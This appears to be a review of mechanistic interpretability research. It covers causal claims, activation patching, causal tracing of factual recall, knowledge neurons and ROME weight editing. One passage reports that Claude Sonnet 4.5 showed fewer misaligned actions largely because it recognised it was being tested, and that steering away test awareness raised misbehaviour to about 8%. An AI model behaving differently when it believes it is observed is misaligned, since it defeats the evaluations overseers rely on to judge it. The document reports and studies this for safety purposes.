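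Joshi and colleagues also classify some claims and methods inconsistently. Their coding rules class "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" under association. Interchange interventions are under intervention in the rules but under counterfactual in the checklist. The rules also treat "necessary" as an overstatement of any ablation result, which is wrong if the claim is about particular prompts and a stated baseline. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader could take the wording, not whether the findings are correct. "Roughly half" is a reasonable summary of that measurement, but not an estimate of how many causal claims are false.

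Lin and Liu examined whether papers state the assumptions under which their evidence would identify a cause. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit covers every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They object that papers report a good score, such as high faithfulness, in place of these assumptions, and argue that such a score doesn't establish that the evidence identifies a cause.

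They audited ten papers in detail and coded another sample of 30 papers only from titles, abstracts and other metadata.

| | Ten papers | 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | One | Two |
| Papers with a section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that use a score as causal support without separately stating assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are resolved |
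| Agreement on disclosure of assumptions (Cohen's kappa) | Not measurable | 0.26 |
| Agreement on the use of scores as causal support | Not measurable | 0.43 |

Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so 0.26 is low. Lin and Liu suggest that the coders disagreed because papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding rule would also produce disagreement.

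The absence of dedicated sections, which they regard as their most robust finding, is weakly supported for the 30 papers, because an abstract doesn't show which sections a paper contains. The audit of ten papers did include a search of the main text, and six of the ten discussed their assumptions at least partly. The slogan also overstates the contrast between validation and identification. For instance, the completeness test for the indirect-object circuit directly checks, though imperfectly, whether the circuit leaves out important pathways.

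Their remedy borrows from econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal estimate. Interpretability researchers would state whether they are making a causal claim, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if an assumption fails. This takes little work, and its value doesn't depend on the exact results of either audit.

### Causes that the tests miss

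Interventions can miss parts of a mechanism even when the estimand is well defined. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause but not without it.

One difficulty is overdetermination, where either of two causes is enough to produce the effect (an OR arrangement). Mueller warns that researchers will systematically miss such causes, which is true if they only ablate components one at a time.

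The right remedy for redundancy depends on whether the backup head already produces the answer on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, a researcher can hold it at its normal value while ablating the main head. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) similarly defines a "context-sensitive necessity", which it evaluates relative to a set of other variables. If the backup does already produce the answer, the researcher has to ablate both heads together, and the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples to test.

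Mueller's other difficulty is that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Let A be 1 if the boulder rolls, B be 1 if the hiker ducks, and C be 1 if she survives:

B = A

C = 1 − A(1 − B)

Ducking (B) depends on the boulder (A). Survival (C) depends on ducking, since C drops to 0 if the boulder rolls and we set B to 0. But survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the boulder both creates the danger and triggers the ducking that avoids it, so C is 1 whether A is 0 or 1.

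A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output would therefore drop A, even though A explains why B is active. Mueller found a possible case in how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found a circuit of features for this behaviour in which an important layer 3 feature, which promotes the next number, had no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers in the first layer, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

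Mueller concludes that dependence in neural networks will generally not pass along chains, because the conditions known to guarantee this rarely hold. For a chain from A to B to C, one set of conditions requires every path from A to C to go through B, but networks usually have many other paths. Even without a guarantee, though, dependence may still pass along the chain in most cases. The Pythia result is also compatible with early features affecting the output, but too weakly for the first search to keep them.

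Including every local dependency would make a circuit unreadable, so the choice of which to keep should depend on what the circuit is for. Mueller suggests that components with a direct effect on the output may be enough for someone who wants to prune or edit a model. A researcher who wants to predict how the model will behave on new inputs also needs to know how it builds its intermediate features.

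### Statistical guarantees for a score

Papers usually report a patching effect or an interchange accuracy as a single number from a limited set of runs. Asiaee treats this number as an estimate of an average, θ, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If each run gets a score between 0 and 1, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n runs is within

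√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ. With 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is about 0.03.

The formula holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. If she keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, each check gives her another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that hold for every n at once. The simplest version allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth run. These probabilities add up to δ, so the total risk stays at 5% however often she checks, but the margin after 2,000 runs is wider, at about 0.07.

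In a more efficient version, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against a candidate value of θ. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. We can therefore reject a candidate if the gambler reaches 20 dollars by betting against it. When the scores vary little, we can reject wrong candidates quickly. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, this reduced the margin after 2,000 runs to about 0.005. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered an average of 0.972 of the clean score, and 357 runs were enough to establish that the true average was at least 0.95.

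Researchers can also look for failures without biasing the estimate. If they sample a suspicious intervention three times as often as the stated distribution specifies, they can correct for this by giving each result a third of the weight.

Asiaee's results also show how much a fidelity score depends on the choice of interventions. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one simplified version kept half of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When each retained unit's value had a 10% chance of being swapped for its value on another image, the simplified and original networks agreed 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 69% of the time, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without the swap probability.

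The method requires clipping scores to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide problems. A circuit that omits negative heads and overshoots the network's score on some prompts would get a 1 on those prompts. And, as Asiaee acknowledges, the method solves the problem of estimation but not identification. For example, a flexible alignment map on a random network could get a very narrow interval close to 100%.

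### Is success on a useful task enough?

Some researchers doubt that a full causal account is the right goal. Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now measure progress by proxy tasks, whose clear results should indicate progress towards making advanced AI safe.

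Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers got this useful result without knowing the model's full algorithm. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) adds that simple steering was more effective here than complex methods.

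The team learned the same lesson from its work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it made the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but it was unclear what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. The researchers learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data. This turned out to be mostly false. They don't think ambitious reverse-engineering should stop. One commenter on the post objects that major scientific discoveries rarely come from people who plan for a particular application, though the team does leave room for exploratory work.

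Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Ruling them out again requires identification. In the Claude example, the steering result directly shows that misaligned behaviour is more common with the vector subtracted. The conclusion that matters for safety, that Claude would misbehave this often if it didn't think it was being tested, is a counterfactual about a high-level variable. But subtracting the vector might have weakened Claude's ethical behaviour in some other way, which would also have raised the rate.

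Comparing the results with those from equally strong steering vectors unrelated to testing would help distinguish these explanations. This would take far less work than reverse-engineering the model, so pragmatists have no reason to reject it. The reply is therefore a good argument against relying on the proxy score alone, but it doesn't show that researchers need a complete causal model before they can use a result.

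## What do causal experiments show about where facts are recalled?

Causal experiments suggest that language models recall simple facts in stages. Early and middle MLP layers build up information at the last token of the subject's name, and attention heads in later layers carry the relevant part to the end of the prompt. The evidence for these stages is fairly good in several families of models, but there is much weaker evidence that a particular layer or neuron holds a particular fact.

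### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. One example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The researcher corrupts the run by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), so that the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". She then repeats the corrupted run, but restores the residual stream at one layer and position to its value in the clean run.

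If P is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P* its probability in the corrupted run and P*(h) its probability after restoring the state h, then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*

In Pearl's terms, the subject is the cause and the restored state is the mediator.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicts correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Meng and colleagues call this drop the total effect and report an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then compared how much of the drop different restorations reversed.

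| Restored in the corrupted run | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at the last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP layers at the last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention layers at the last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention layers at the last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | 8.0 |

A large effect at the end of the prompt is expected, because the network's prediction is computed from that position. The new discovery was the early site, at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so the MLP and attention figures come from restoring ten layers at once, about a fifth of the network, and don't identify any one layer.

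A further experiment tested what the MLPs do at the early site. The researchers restored a clean state at the last subject token but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing the attention layers made no such difference. This suggests that the low-layer states depend on the middle-layer MLPs to influence the answer, and that the higher-layer states already contain most of what those MLPs contribute.

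From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recognise the subject and recall its properties, and that attention in high layers copies the result to the last token. They found a similar early site in two smaller GPT-2 models, in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and in GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although the layer with the largest effect varied. Some facts did not fit this pattern. For example, when the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

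### What restoring a state doesn't show

Causal tracing tests sufficiency, and the state at the last subject token is partly sufficient. Restoring it at layer 15 recovers 8.7 of the 18.6 points, or about 47%. (An appendix to the same paper gives the average probability after this restoration as 15.0%, which would make the recovery about 35%.) If we choose the best layer separately for each fact, the average probability rises to 19.5%, about 60% of the way back to the clean run. Restoring one state is thus often enough to recover much of the answer's probability, as long as the words that express the relation, such as "is in downtown", are intact.

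Like any denoising experiment, this one doesn't show that the state is necessary. It also can't find components that only handle the relation, because no noise is added to the relation words.

Restoring an activation also can't show which weights hold the fact, because the clean state at "Needle" contains the result of everything the network has computed there so far. Suppose the MLPs only work out that "Space Needle" names a particular building, and an attention head's weights later map that building to "Seattle". Restoring the state at "Needle" would still recover the answer, although the MLPs would hold no information about the city. Freezing the MLPs doesn't rule this out, since early states would still need the MLPs to identify the building. To test which weights hold a fact, Meng and colleagues used a second kind of intervention, editing the weights.

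### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had already made a more specific claim, that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They studied a 12-layer BERT model, which has 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, on prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron at the position of the blank, they calculated

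score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal value, P(v) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value v, and P′ is the derivative of P. In practice, they approximated the integral in 20 steps. They kept high-scoring neurons that many differently worded prompts for the same fact had in common, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers.

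Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 29% would take a probability of 40% to about 28%. The same interventions on neurons chosen only for being highly active changed the probability by less than 2%.

The suppression result is less informative than it looks. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability falls when we set that one neuron to zero. The method therefore selects neurons whose individual removal lowers the probability, so we would expect removing them together to lower it too. The doubling result is better evidence, because the score doesn't use activations above w̄.

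Dai and colleagues also found that the neurons were more active on web text that mentions both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, than on text that mentions only the subject, with random words blanked out. This suggests that the neurons respond to more than the subject's name. But a neuron that is active whenever the missing word should be a city would show the same difference, and two facts with the same relation did share an average of 1.23 neurons.

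In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely before plural nouns, including words the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is common before plural nouns but doesn't require one. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together, not just the grammatical rule.

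These edits rarely changed which word the model preferred. Niu and colleagues report this result for four sets of sentences, and at most 5.2% of the model's choices flipped in any set. They also cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons made a model give the intended new answer to a factual question in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. By this standard, the neurons contribute to an answer but usually don't determine it.

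Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their results undermine the idea that a few neurons hold a fact. But finding grammar with the same method doesn't show that MLPs hold no facts, because an MLP acting as a lookup table could store both. Niu and colleagues also point out that Dai and colleagues locate facts in the upper layers while Meng and colleagues locate them in the middle. These findings may not conflict, since Dai and colleagues looked at the position of the answer and Meng and colleagues at the end of the subject. A more serious problem for causal tracing is that Niu and colleagues found no clear division between an early MLP site and a late attention site in their grammar traces or in many of their fact traces.

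### Recall in three steps

Tracing shows where a clean state can bring back an answer, but not how the information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and propose three steps:

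1. Early MLP layers enrich the state at the last subject token with many of the subject's attributes.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject.

Their main test was attention knockout. They stopped the last position from reading certain earlier positions by setting the corresponding attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention proportions zero. They did this for nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Knockout complements causal tracing because it tests whether the blocked connections are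 necessary. The results support the claim that the relation reaches the last position before the subject's attributes do.

For the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the state at the last subject token and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

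A word can be related to the subject without being the answer, so this measure alone doesn't tie enrichment to recall. In a second experiment, the researchers made later attention layers read the subject's state from an early layer, before the MLPs had enriched it. Extraction then succeeded up to 50% less often, which does tie recall to enrichment.

They decoded each attention layer's output at the last position in the same way, and counted an extraction as successful if the top word was the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL. The rate fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other tokens. For MLP layers, the rate was 31.3%, so attention isn't the only way these models extract an answer.

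The attention heads also seem to do more than copy information from the subject's state. In that state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vocabulary, but in the attention layer's output it ranked first. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. The mappings in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, an eighth of its total. If this reading of the weights is right, attention holds part of the model's factual knowledge, a possibility that causal tracing leaves open. But the researchers read the mappings from the weights without intervening on them, and the logit lens is only approximate.

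Attention knockout also has a limitation, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge. The last position may still get information about the subject indirectly, through the words after the subject. Later layers may also compensate for the blocked heads, as in the Hydra effect. Either effect would make the subject's tokens look less important than they are.

### Several contributions to one answer

The three-step account suggests that the relation selects one attribute from the enriched subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that much of the selection happens by addition. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia family, they examined prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and divided each attention head's direct effect on the logits according to the tokens it read from. They describe four contributions:

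- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and promote its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP layers at the last token also promote many answers that fit the relation.

Suppose that subject heads add 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and that relation heads add 3 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gets 6, while "Rome" and "Spain" get 3 each. The two groups' contributions to the logit of "Italy" simply add up, but whether "Italy" ranks first depends on an AND of the two groups, because either group alone leaves it tied with another answer. Researchers who look for a single place where the model retrieves "Italy" will therefore miss part of the mechanism.

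Subject heads can also promote attributes irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still clearly promotes "basketball". This is hard to reconcile with a mechanism in which the relation always determines what the heads extract, but it makes sense if other components can outweigh the irrelevant attributes. Patching the most important relation heads caused no average loss in performance, which suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject.

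The evidence has limits. The dataset is small and handwritten, and an answer counts as correct if it is among the model's top ten words, although it usually ranks first. Splitting an effect by source token can mislead, because information about the subject may already have moved to the relation's tokens. The method also measures only direct effects.

If a model recalls a fact by enriching the subject's representation and then extracting an attribute from it, recall runs only from subject to attribute. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "A" when asked about B. Training on "A is B" strengthens the route from A to B but not the separate route from B to A. They describe their evidence as indirect.

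### One fact, several layers

If causal tracing found the layer that holds a fact, rewording the prompt should not change the result. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (*KnowledgeDebugger*, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 XL with a tool they built to explore such methods.

| Prompt | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
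| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

Six prompts about two facts are far too few to estimate how unstable tracing is. Benz and colleagues say other facts gave similar results, but they also say that the layers tended to fall in the same region and that firm conclusions would need a larger study. They report only the top layer for each prompt. If the effect is almost as large in the neighbouring layers, a small change could move the peak a long way without the mechanism really changing.

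The first and third prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so with a causal mask, the clean activations at "Tower" are identical in every layer. If tracing measures the last subject token, as in the original method, then what the model has recalled at that token is the same for both prompts. The peak's move from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how the model uses that state in the rest of the prompt, or from the random noise, so the peak can't simply be the layer that holds the fact.

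### Newer and different models

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tests on 17 models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 100 facts that the tested model could recall. Causal tracing again found strong effects in early layers at the last subject token. In most GPT and Llama models, these effects came from the MLPs. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers had large effects too.

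The researchers then restored a clean state but reset either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs in the most important layers to their corrupted values. The table shows how much of the indirect effect this removed.

| Model | Attention corrupted | MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

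By this test, the MLPs matter most in all four models. In another test, Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. But here, zeroing early attention layers in the Qwen models made the models' top 50 predictions much less related to the subject. The researchers trust this last test more and conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

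Another explanation fits all three results without placing the facts in attention. Early attention has to bring the first part of a name to its last token, so that the state at "Tower" represents "Eiffel Tower". Restoring attention's output in a corrupted run brings back the name, and setting it to zero in a clean run prevents the model from putting the name together. But once a clean state contains the whole name, corrupting attention does little harm, whereas the MLPs still have to look up what the name refers to. Meng and colleagues suggested something similar about the stronger early attention effects they saw in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL for reading the name. But the number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because Choe and colleagues found no clear attention effect in some GPT-2 and Llama models with few layers.

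The two sites also appear in masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, some of them diffusion models, and found an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late one at the answer position, mainly in attention. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, so recall seems more spread out in them. Qwen and Dream, a diffusion model initialised from Qwen, also had a smaller early attention effect, in line with the results of Choe and colleagues.

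Later work also supports the role of attention in extraction. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that change over time in four open-weight models. For example, the year determines the answer to "In 2010, the president of France was". The study found two routes by which the year affects the answer. In the first, the year changes the state at the last subject token, and attention heads sensitive to the relation then read from that state. Ablating what these heads read there impaired correct predictions, so their contribution was necessary to some extent. In the second, the last position reads the year directly, and MLPs there turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models used both routes on most prompts, and the contributions added up, much as in Chughtai and colleagues' account. The first route also shows that the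 state at the subject depends on the words before it, so it is more than a fixed list of attributes.

Together, these studies replicate the early site at the last subject token, the large role of MLPs there and the later role of attention. They don't find the same split between MLPs and attention in every model. The models that Choe and colleagues tested have at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

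These experiments also all concern predicting the next token, whereas a reasoning model can write many tokens before it answers. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) extracted the related facts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned in its reasoning and gave them back to the model as context. This helped the model recall the answer even with reasoning switched off. Recalling one fact can therefore extend over many generated tokens. The experiment changed only the text, so it doesn't show which components used the added facts.

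## Why does the place that tracing finds not predict where a fact can be edited?

Causal tracing finds activations that carry a fact while the network answers one prompt. An edit changes weights, and it succeeds wherever the new weights can override the rest of the network's contribution to the old answer. This is possible in many layers, including some that may have had no part in recalling the original fact.

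### Writing a fact into one matrix

After their tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues introduced an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second of the two matrices in one MLP layer. This matrix, W₂, is written here as W. It maps the vector k of neuron values to the output v = Wk. ROME treats W as a key-value store, in which the key k identifies the subject and the value v contains what the layer retrieves about it. The key here is the whole vector of neuron values, whereas in the lookup-table picture of an MLP each neuron has its own key.

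Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris.

1. Run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" after various random openings, and average the neuron values at the last subject token. This gives the key k*.
2. Search by gradient descent for a vector v* that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
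3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*, while changing its output for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which directions ordinary keys use. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, which is what "rank-one" means. For any other key k, the edited layer returns

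Ŵk = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

For k*, s is 1, so the layer returns exactly v*. In a layer with two neurons, where C is the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0), the key (0, 1) has s = 0 and the edit doesn't affect it, but the key (0.6, 0.8) has s = 0.6 and gets 60% of the change. The edit therefore also changes the layer's output for subjects whose keys resemble the Space Needle's.

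Dividing by k*ᵀC⁻¹k* can also cause an edit to damage the model. Benz and colleagues made a single edit to GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose fiftyfold. The denominator differed from its usual range by a factor of about a thousand. Earlier work had found that such collapses come from subjects that are a single token at the start of the prompt, and a corrected version of ROME prevents these collapses.

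Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, with three tests for a successful edit: the new answer should become more probable than the old one, this should also hold when the prompt is reworded, and similar subjects should keep their true answers. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, other Seattle landmarks should stay in Seattle. The table gives the share of cases that pass each test in GPT-2 XL.

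| Method | New answer wins | New answer wins on rewordings | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME also worked best at the last subject token, and edits made around layer 18, close to the site that tracing had found, carried over best to rewordings. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the middle MLP layers store facts. But they also conjectured that any one of those layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can store a fact, but the original fact may have been stored in another layer.

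### Comparing the two fact by fact

Tracing effects and edit success both peaked in the middle layers when averaged over many facts, but this could happen even if the trace for a particular fact didn't predict the best layer for editing that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly.

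For each fact, they traced the MLP layers in groups of five and recorded how much of the lost probability each group restored. The traces often peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target in this model, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then applied ROME separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

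rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, the score should be higher at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in scores (R²) is explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. Layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

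These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict within a layer. The failure at the last layer follows from the causal graph, because there is no attention layer after layer 28 to carry a value written at "Needle" to the end of the prompt. The lack of a later attention layer may therefore account for a large part of the 94.7%.

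But the result also holds where scores vary more. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, the choice of layer explained 67.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 67.8%. For ROME's score on rewordings, the layer explained 27.9%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset of questions, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them. For the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should have been most useful, it added 0.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

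### Four other editing tasks

Perhaps installing a false answer is the wrong task to compare with tracing, which restores a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, each with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five adjacent layers. The last column of the table gives the largest increase in R² that tracing provided with any of these methods, beyond what the choice of layer explained.

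| Task | Aim for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Largest gain from tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely than it already is | 1.1 |
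| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when the subject is noised | 3.2 |

Tracing results did relate somewhat to editing success in fact forcing, a task that has little practical use but copies the set-up of causal tracing. The relation appeared mainly with fine-tuning, where tracing explained an additional 2.7 percentage points of the variation in success when one layer was edited and 3.2 when five were. With ROME, it added 0.3. In the best case, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variation, so tracing accounted for about 9% of the rest. Someone who wanted to force a fact would still do better by always editing an early-to-middle layer than by following the trace.

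Hase and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the noised input produces the relation between tracing results and edit success, not the choice of answer or the direction of the change. Amplification and forcing both aim for the true answer, but only forcing uses a noised subject. Erasure and amplification push the same answer in opposite directions, with similar results. So restoring an old answer does differ from installing a new one, but that difference can't be the main reason tracing fails to predict edits.

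### Changing a fact in a layer that never held it

A better explanation is that none of ROME's three steps involves finding the old answer. ROME needs a layer where the neuron values distinguish the subject from others, and a value that later layers will turn into the new answer. A network with two MLP layers and two possible answers shows that a layer can meet both conditions without storing the fact.

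Suppose that for the subject "Space Needle", layer 1 adds nothing to either city's score and layer 2 adds 4 to the score of "Seattle". Noise on the subject stops layer 2 from recognising it. We also assume that layer 2 recognises the subject whatever layer 1 adds to the city scores.

| Run | Layer 1 adds (Seattle, Paris) | Layer 2 adds (Seattle, Paris) | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | Seattle |
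| Noised subject | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Tie |
| Noised, layer 1's clean output restored | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Tie |
| Noised, layer 2's clean output restored | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | Seattle |
| Clean, after an edit to layer 1 | 0, 8 | 4, 0 | 4, 8 | Paris |

Tracing correctly finds the fact in layer 2, and restoring layer 1 has no effect. Yet editing layer 1 works, giving "Paris" the same 98% probability that "Seattle" had before. The edit has to write an 8 instead of a 4 to overcome layer 2. ROME would find this larger value without any information about layer 2, because it chooses the value by its effect on the final answer.

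Erasing the fact works the same way. If we edit layer 1 to subtract 4 from "Seattle", the two cities tie and the old answer seems gone, although layer 2 still adds 4 to "Seattle". This may be why tracing didn't predict success at erasure either, since Hase and colleagues scored erasure only by the answer's probability.

Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. They also see a difficulty, because later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers at will badly damages it. They cite a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues for this, while Meng and colleagues cite it for the finding that layers can change places with little effect. Both could be true if neighbouring layers are roughly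 interchangeable and distant ones are not.

A case study by Benz and colleagues fits the override account. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", the logit lens first shows a word related to South Africa among the top ten at layer 39, and "South" becomes the top word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" is the top word from layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored country, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one fact, but the earlier appearance of the answer suggests that the edit produces it by a more direct route.

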